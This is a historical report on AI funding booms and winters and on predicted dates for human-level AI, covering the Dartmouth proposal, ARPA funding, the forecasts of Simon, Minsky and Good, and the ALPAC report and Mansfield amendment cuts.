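# AI booms, winters and funding, and the dates predicted for human-level AI

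## What an AI winter is, and how predictions of human-level AI are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field under that name in 1956, when four researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, held a summer workshop on it at Dartmouth College. Since then, it has gone through booms, when money, attention and expectations rise fast, and AI winters, when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. Researchers were already using the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, when a panel discussed how to avoid one (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). During booms and winters alike, people have predicted dates for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do. A timeline prediction is a statement of when such a machine will exist, or will probably exist. Readers have reason to ask whether the predicted dates change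 with funding, and how much to discount a date offered during a boom.

Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) give the usual account of two summers and two winters in *A Brief History of AI*. After Dartmouth, programs that proved theorems and played checkers raised high hopes, and the US defence research agency ARPA (DARPA from the early 1970s) paid generously for more. Results fell short of the promises, and after two critical reports, one American and one British, both governments cut their support. Money came back in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. That industry then collapsed too. AI returned to prominence in the 2010s with deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons on examples. Historians agree that the 1980s boom collapsed, but in his Communications of the ACM column *There Was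 No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), Thomas Haigh disputes that the 1970s downturn was a winter.

In rough outline the periods are:

- 1956 to 1970: the founders' optimism
- 1966 to 1974: funding cuts in the United States and Britain
- the 1980s: the expert-systems boom and its collapse
- 1988 to 2011: AI out of favour
- 2012 to 2023: deep learning
- 2024 to 2026: the investment boom

Some of them overlap, because the first cuts came while the founders were still optimistic.

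### Four things inside the word "hype"

People often describe this history as hype rising and falling, using one word for money, public attention, the size and activity of the research community, and the dates predicted for human-level AI. Each of these has its own record, and the records do not always show the same trend.

Government agencies, companies and investors all fund AI, but public and private funding don't necessarily rise and fall together. Still, Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives the booms, and that the busts that follow reduce research funding as well as commercial investment. A laboratory with no commercial products can therefore lose its grants when the industry fails.

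*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measures public attention to AI through coverage in the New York Times. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles published from 1986 to 2016 and extracted some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid raters judged each paragraph for its relevance to AI and for its optimism or pessimism. The share of the newspaper's articles that were about AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995, then rose steeply from late 2009. The tone hardly changed, even during the winter, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole thirty years.

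In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), also in Communications of the ACM, Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts phrases in a large collection of English books, and found that mentions of artificial intelligence in 2010 were less than a third of their 1980s peak and still falling. Coverage in the Times was already rising by then. The difference may be because books take longer to write and publish, but it means that even attention to AI has no single turning point.

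The AI research community can grow while funding shrinks. Membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while the best-known American laboratories faced tighter military funding. The community did shrink by one measure after the 1980s boom, as combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But in *Between the Booms* (2024), a column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left the subject. Start-up money vanished, and the growing scarcity of grants hurt graduate students and postdocs most.

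Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reading several histories of the field and tracing many predictions to their original sources. Muehlhauser concludes that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems. The best-known collection of predictions has only three individual published predictions from 1971 to 1992. Muehlhauser found several predictions missing from the collection, but three is still very few for a period that includes a boom worth billions of dollars.

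Still, there is good reason to expect funding and predicted dates to move together. On Haigh's account, early AI research took place in a handful of laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and produced little that anyone could sell. It therefore depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Under those conditions, predicting an early date helps researchers win funding, and those who doubt the date have a motive to keep quiet. But researchers can also win money by promising something much smaller, such as a machine translator or a self-driving vehicle, without mentioning human-level AI. How far the four things moved together may differ between periods, so it has to be checked against the record of each one.

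### Putting predictions on one scale

A timeline prediction has three numbers: the year it was made, the predicted year for human-level AI, and the number of years between them, which this report calls the years ahead.

years ahead = year named − year made

A researcher who said in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 1990 was looking 20 years ahead. Predictions made decades apart can be compared by this gap rather than by date, since almost any date predicted in the 1960s now looks early simply because it has passed.

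Much of what people say about the future of AI contains no date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a timeline. Others were conditional scenarios (if someone builds a cheap machine of this kind, mass unemployment follows), plans, or arguments about obstacles. The dated predictions took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year to compare them. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance in a probability estimate, and the median expert's answer for a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, he used that date unchanged.

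These rules involve judgement, and different rules give different dates. The research group AI Impacts edited the same collection for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had commissioned the original. For each statement, it recorded up to two years implied by the speaker, the earliest by which human-level AI was more likely than not and the latest at which it was still unlikely. Someone who says only that AI will not be here by 2080 has just the second year recorded. On the edited collection, Armstrong's method gives a median of 2030, while the AI Impacts method gives medians of 2037 for "more likely than not" and 2033 for "still unlikely".

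Two methods can give median dates only a few years apart and still date individual predictions very differently. If one person says that AI will come in about 100 years and another says within about 100 years, they may well mean the same thing, but taking the midpoint of the second statement puts them fifty years apart. The AI Impacts method can instead give a date that is much too late. If someone remarks that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the prediction is recorded as 3000, even if the speaker expects AI much sooner.

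The definition of human-level AI matters more than any of this. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when to expect "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

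An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first, or very soon after it. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. The wording or order of the questions may have caused it. People who dated full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, one at a time, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A shift of ten or twenty years between two surveys means little unless both used the same question. A shared label does not guarantee this, since writers use HLMI (high-level machine intelligence), AGI (artificial general intelligence) and "human-level AI" for overlapping but different things.

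### Three kinds of cluster

Claims about AI predictions are often claims that they cluster, and a cluster can lie in any of the three numbers. Take five invented predictions:

| Prediction | Year made | Year named | Years ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1965 | 1985 | 20 |
| B | 1965 | 2000 | 35 |
| C | 1965 | 2015 | 50 |
| D | 1980 | 2000 | 20 |
| E | 1995 | 2015 | 20 |

A, B and C cluster in the year made. Three predictions in 1965 make it a busy year, as one might expect in a boom, but their number alone is no sign of optimism, and the dates they give differ by as much as thirty years. B and D cluster in the date named, as do C and E. This can happen when people at different times extrapolate the same trend, such as the growth of computing power up to some estimate of the brain's. A, D and E cluster in the years ahead. Their dates differ, but each puts human-level AI twenty years away,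 in 1965, 1980 and 1995 respectively. This is the pattern behind the old joke that AI is always twenty years off, and it would suggest that people predict twenty years more from habit than from evidence.

The three are harder to separate with real data. If nearly all the predictions were made in the same few years, those that name similar dates will also have similar distances between the year of the prediction and the date it names, so no one can tell which of the two patterns is present. AI Impacts notes that most predictions in its version of the collection fall within twenty years of one another, and that similar results across such a short span are unsurprising.

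### Statements, surveys and forecasts

A public statement is a date that someone chose to give in a book, talk or interview. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, gives several reasons why such dates should skew early. People who expect human-level AI in ten years have more reason to talk about it than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print their predictions. Suppose ten authors each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a later collector will find only the early dates. Collectors can also add to the bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of conversation, by 2029. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's prediction that one would, but not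 Kapor's prediction that none would.

Surveys avoid much of this bias because the organisers choose whom to ask, and people don't need a striking opinion to take part. To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by roughly similar people. The survey medians ranged from two years earlier than the statements to 23 years later, and AI Impacts estimates that the bias typically shifts the dates in public statements earlier by less than a decade. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and only loosely matched.

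Survey results depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 in the second's. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, describes a bias that affects surveys of AI researchers. People who think AI is a solvable problem are more likely to enter the field, and even more likely to work directly on general intelligence. In AI Impacts' data, researchers working on general intelligence gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. They may also know more, so the two-decade gap is closer to an upper limit on the bias than to a measurement of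 it.

A probability forecast gives the odds of a defined event, and the forecaster can revise it openly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes revisions several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier again. The Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It is much narrower than human-level AI, so dates for the two should not be listed in the same column of a table. If a median date passes without the event, the forecast has not failed in the way a flat prediction would, because the forecaster gave even odds of that outcome. Judging such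 forecasts therefore requires many of them, or the probabilities the forecaster gave for other dates.

Muehlhauser knew of only one expert survey before 2005, from 1972, which leaves only volunteered statements for judging the 1980s boom and most of the long winter after it. Surveys became more common from 2005. If the typical predicted date moves later after that, part of the shift, perhaps several years, may come from asking people who would never have volunteered a date.

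## The founders' predictions, 1956 to 1970

### The Dartmouth proposal and its grant

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) gave the field its name but did not predict a date for human-level AI. McCarthy and Minsky signed it with Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who had founded information theory. They asked for money to bring ten people together for two months, working from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

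In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon predicted that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They did not promise a finished machine. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of computers, rather than the computers' speed or memory. On that view, a few good ideas might be enough, without better hardware.

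The founders' first sponsor, the Rockefeller Foundation, was wary. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy requested $13,500, and Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Morison told McCarthy that the foundation found the new field hard to grasp clearly, and called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) remembered asking for $15,000, but he was writing without documents, so the archive's figure is more reliable.

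McCarthy doubted that the group spent even the $7,500. Some invitees never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and there was "no real joint work". Only two projects reported results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had a theorem prover, the Logic Theory Machine, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned checkers. McCarthy thought the summer mattered mostly because it gave the subject a name and a public goal. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in the spring of 1958, they got an enthusiastic response. People might not have understood the idea if they had proposed it earlier.

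### Military money without competition

A full research programme needed more money than a foundation would risk, so in the 1950s AI researchers turned to the armed forces. Haigh traces these sponsors in the Communications of the ACM column disputing that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Newell and Simon began their collaboration at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit set up to support the US Air Force. RAND gave them a computer and Shaw's help in programming it. The Navy paid for the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, early networks of simulated neurons. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research both funded Minsky's first work at MIT. Researchers had few other sources of money. The National Science Foundation made few grants for computing research, and McCarthy recalled that IBM turned against AI in 1959 and stayed hostile until about 1983.

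In the 1960s ARPA became the main sponsor of AI research. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. The sums still look small beside those spent on military computing projects such as the SAGE air defence network. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of Cold War spending to pursue their own obsessions.

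ARPA funded groups that its managers already knew, without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. For example, J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT and sent it a great deal of ARPA money. He later rejoined MIT's faculty to run Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project that had absorbed Minsky's AI group, before returning to ARPA for a second term. A modern auditor would object to this approach, but it also produced time-sharing (many people using one computer at once), computer graphics and the beginnings of the internet.

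Licklider, who would soon fund much of American AI, had already published his own expectations. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He estimated that this left about five years to develop a close working partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500". He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he wanted to build the partnership, so he did not need to believe that human-level AI was near.

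ARPA's terms also didn't require a laboratory to promise a date. The closest thing to a target date for a funded project comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was recalling this 25 years later, and Muehlhauser, who quotes him, found no dated forecast by McCarthy himself from those years.

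### Simon's talk of 1957 and essay of 1960

The best-known predictions of the period come from a talk that Simon wrote with Newell and delivered to a meeting of operations researchers in 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". By then, he also predicted, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts from the talk.

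None of the four is a prediction of human-level AI. Simon made that prediction in a separate passage, where he said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had tackled. He did not say how many years this would take. Muehlhauser reads the passage, together with the ten-year predictions, as a sign that Simon expected very general machines within a few decades. This is a fair reading of Simon's mood, but listing 1967 as his date for human-level AI wrongly applies the deadline from the ten-year predictions to this passage.

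Simon warned the audience that working examples were "still very few". His examples included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, the theorem prover, a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, a program that played checkers fairly well, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That was forty years after Simon made the prediction, and he had allowed ten. The predictions about music and psychology are vague enough that people can dispute whether they came true. Simon still defended all four in 1998, when the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In his reply, which Rapaport posted under the title *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport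 and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in an equivalent position.

In 1960 Simon went further, setting at least three time limits in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes two of them, with page numbers. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also wrote that he would be surprised if it took more than a decade to duplicate the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. In the third, the line people usually quote, he predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing "any work that a man can do".

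Simon thought that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem and serving customers face to face, but the usual quotation leaves this out. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees.

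Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. But in the stenographer example the machine is better at every task, and people keep their jobs only because its advantage is smaller in some of them. The example is therefore evidence against reading Simon as predicting that machines would take all the work, but much weaker evidence against reading him as predicting that they would be able to do it. A better reason to doubt that he meant human-level AI is that he thought engineers were much further from replacing human eyes, hands and legs than from replacing human problem-solving. That is hard to reconcile with machines being able to do every kind of work by 1980.

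Langlois finds that the essay's predictions about the division of labour have held up remarkably well, unlike those about the speed of AI research. The essay is the closest Simon came to a timeline prediction in the sense used here, and in it he looked about twenty years ahead. His forecast can be read as ten years, twenty years or well under 25 years.

### Minsky, and the quotation in Life

Minsky's early statements were less exact. In 1961, aged 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He presented this only as a possibility, and a lifetime could have run well into the next century (Minsky died in 2016). He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote, "Within a generation, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25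 or 30 years, he expected this by the 1990s.

*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in Fortune magazine, reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years (1994) the computer would in many ways be smarter than men. Minsky also told Burck that a machine able to hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

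The shortest prediction attributed to Minsky comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching that level it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

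Minsky denied saying it. Histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both quoted by Muehlhauser, report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal as soon as the article appeared. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach opens the article with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and pushing a block off a platform, but Raphael said that the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything to him.

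Darrach's article also misspells Shakey's name as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Darrach wrote that the robot, suitably equipped and programmed, could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier's history, it could barely manage straight corridors.

Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is also uncertain. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing this is from 1981. The earliest he could find for McCarthy saying anything like it is from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and guessed five to 500 years. Either man may have wrongly remembered being as cautious in 1970 as he was later.

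Even so, the quotation should not count as evidence of what Minsky predicted. Three to eight years is far shorter than the thirty years predicted in 1964 or the generation predicted in 1967, and nothing in the state of the field explains the change. The "15 years" from unnamed colleagues rests on the same reporter's word and should also be excluded. Leaving out the Life article removes the most extreme prediction of the period, and most of the remaining predictions are for between ten and 35 years ahead.

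### Good's receding date

I.J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, is the best early forecaster to track over time because he gave numerical forecasts four times in eleven years.

In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He expected that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could then design a better one. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines.

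By 1962 Good was arguing that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so most of the work had gone into earlier animals. A baby would cost many times more than the lizard, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Good guessed 1978 for the whole sequence, including the intelligence explosion. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

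In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, and judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10".

| Year made | What Good predicted | Date named | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (about 1972 to 1989) | 20 (about 13 to 30) |
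| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | by 2000 | up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 (14 to 34) |

Good's predictions of 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970 gave the dates 1979, 1978, 2000 and 1994. These changes do not show that he wavered, because the predictions were not all of the same kind. The 1959 guess was for a more modest machine, and the 1965 statement only set a limit by which the odds were better than even. The fairest comparison is between 1962 and 1970, because both dates are for machines well beyond human ability. By Good's own estimate, such machines were 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

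Good moved his predicted date later during the years when ARPA's funding was most generous. If plentiful money led to earlier predictions, his date should have moved earlier, though four guesses by one mathematician are weak evidence about a whole field. The simpler explanation is that by 1970 nobody had built the lizard, and 1978 was only eight years away.

### Why early dates seemed reasonable

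Programs of the late 1950s did things that most people had thought only humans could do. The Logic Theory Machine found its own proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's foundational work on logic, and at least one was shorter and more elegant than theirs. Samuel's checkers program eventually beat him consistently. By 1960 another IBM program was proving plane geometry theorems at about the speed of Brooklyn high-school students, and Licklider noted that it made similar mistakes.

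In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh reconstruct the reasoning behind the Dartmouth plan without hindsight. The organisers had long experience of making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving it until it worked, and intelligence seemed to be another problem of that type. They also assumed that tasks hard for people would be hard for machines, and that easy ones would be easy. Computers were already doing advanced mathematics, so there was no obvious reason to expect them to struggle with understanding a sentence, which is easy for a small child. Researchers later found that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This is now called Moravec's paradox, but nobody had encountered it in 1955.

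Chess encouraged the same mistake. Edward Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, and McCorduck wrote in 1983 that the first AI researchers believed anyone who understood the essence of great chess would understand the core of human intelligence. If a few general principles lie behind all thinking, chess is as good a place as any to find them, and predicting a computer chess champion within ten years implies progress far beyond chess. With hindsight, Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought someone should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

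The founders should have worried more about their hardware. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had a memory of 73,728 bits. Armstrong and his co-authors point out that anyone who believed such a computer could be made intelligent had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Minsky came close to saying so in 1961. The IBM 704 had about a three-millionth of the speed of a 2015 smartphone, but he thought it possible, though doubtful, that with a larger memory it could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas.

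Sponsors in the 1960s also had no record of failed AI forecasts to consult. Long-range forecasting was respected and received government money, and researchers had not yet published studies showing how badly experts predict. Bold promises were normal throughout computing, and someone who dismissed them all would have been wrong about most of the field. Haigh observes that engineers eventually exceeded the promises made about graphics, databases and communication between computer users.

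### What a reader of the time could have known

The most substantial criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report published by RAND, where Newell and Simon had started. Dreyfus argued that work on games, translation, problem-solving and pattern recognition had in each case brought quick success on simple cases and then diminishing returns. He thought this was because people stay dimly aware of a whole situation, see what matters in it without checking everything else, and tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it, rather than working through explicit rules. If so, adding more rules would not take a program from the easy cases to the hard ones, just as learning to distil had brought alchemists no nearer to making gold.

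Historians disagree about how good Dreyfus's report was. McCorduck's account gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus was a badly informed critic whom the field was right to ignore, while Crevier and others thought he was right on many points but needlessly rude. Muehlhauser expected to side with McCorduck, then read the report and found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and those who did often misstated its claims. Dreyfus had made that easier by writing that things were impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Muehlhauser, who read the report about fifty years later, admits that his judgment involves some hindsight.

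Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, also had doubts. In 1961 he told a panel that attempts to simulate thought had met with only qualified success. He said computers were good at long calculations but poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and he suspected that these would need a different type of machine, in which no single component had a simple function. In 1963 he compared AI research to drilling for oil, "with many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming, which relies on rules of thumb, over the next ten or twenty years. He thought machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

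McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce, another member of that 1961 panel, out of his doubts. Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and said at the outset that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

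In Fortune in October 1964, Burck described Newell, Simon and Minsky as optimists and contrasted them with Samuel, who insisted that people would have to understand intelligence far better before they could program it. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's wiring was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT disagreed about almost everything, but both compared AI researchers to pioneers at the edge of an unknown continent who had so far tested their axes on twigs. The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that anyone would soon give a machine the mixture of motives that shapes human thought.

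In the same article, Simon told Burck that he stood by his 1957 predictions, which had three years left to run. Yet no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice, which Samuel explained by saying that nobody had given chess enough time or thought. Readers therefore had good reason to expect the chess prediction to fail, and to trust Simon's larger predictions less.

A careful reader could have known that the early dates were the opinion of only one side. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after studying the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly in their company. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously attempted a forecast, he guesses, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. Finding a better date would have been much harder. Shannon did not offer one. Samuel was cautious, but he thought that in about twenty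 years businessmen might talk to computers about their problems almost as they did to other employees, which was also far too early. The most defensible forecast in 1964 was probably a very wide range, like Licklider's 10 or 500 years, which would have been of little use in drawing up a budget.

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers don't discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive, and he thinks most of the field may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined, only five come from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. "The founders' optimism" therefore describes the views of a few prominent men. The first known survey of their colleagues dates from 1972.

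## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1974 and what researchers then predicted

Sponsors cut AI funding in these years partly because they lost patience with researchers' broken promises, which is the usual explanation. Most of those promises were for translated documents or useful military systems and included no date for human-level AI. Congress also restricted military research for reasons that had little to do with AI.

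### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded about ten years of research on it, mostly because they hoped to read Russian scientific papers. In 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce, who chaired it, had asked Minsky in 1961 whether he would live long enough to see a computer read handwriting.

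The committee published its findings as the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report. It defined machine translation as turning a text into useful English with no human translator or editor, and concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people reading human translations. Editing the output made it readable but removed the saving. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33.

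There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need.

The committee also printed samples to show how an early success had misled people. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into clean English. Ten years later, one system the committee sampled translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another left the reader to choose between "onion" and "bow". The 1954 sentences were easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this comparison was unfair, because the demonstration program handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later systems had to handle whatever text they received. The objection is reasonable, but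 it supports the committee's main point that success on chosen examples was weak evidence of success on ordinary ones. Dreyfus had made the same complaint about AI in general a year before the report.

Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but funding had begun to decline earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic and spending less for four or five years. A few projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. According to *The Nebulous future of machine translation*, a note in *Communications of the ACM*, the report's bad publicity disturbed many government research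 administrators and left the field's future uncertain.

Pierce had not wanted to stop research on language. Colleagues feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to abandon computational linguistics, so he added a recommendation that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on the field. That was more than the agencies had been spending each year on machine translation, if Hutchins is right that only $12 or $13 million of the committee's ten-year total of $20 million went to American research.

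Failed predictions were a large part of the cause here. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had soured many people. He then predicted "freely usable machine translation" within four to five years, perhaps sooner. His project had been without government money for about three years, so generous funding cannot explain his optimism, although the hope of regaining some might. Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's project, was more careful, telling the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that the necessary knowledge was missing and it was "anybody's guess" when it would be found.

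### Congress, DARPA and basic research

In *Public Law 91-121*, signed on 19 November 1969, the U.S. Congress barred the armed forces from spending that year's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This restriction is known as the Mansfield amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. *Public Law 91-441*, passed on 7 October 1970, required only a "potential relationship" to a military function, as judged by the Secretary of Defense. Congress added that the National Science Foundation should pay for a larger share of basic research.

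In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh dates the legislation to 1973 and describes it as a ban on work not directly related to military needs. The statutes show that the date is wrong and that the description fits only the 1969 wording. The wrong date puts the law in the same year as the British report on AI, which makes the two look like parts of a single collapse. Haigh's account of the motive is more useful. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, and they were not reacting to Simon's or Minsky's predictions.

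The strict rule lasted less than a year, but the pressure on AI laboratories was clearest in 1975. MIT's Project MAC had been spending about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their research as essentially free of immediate applications during the first 10 to 15 years of the agency's AI funding.

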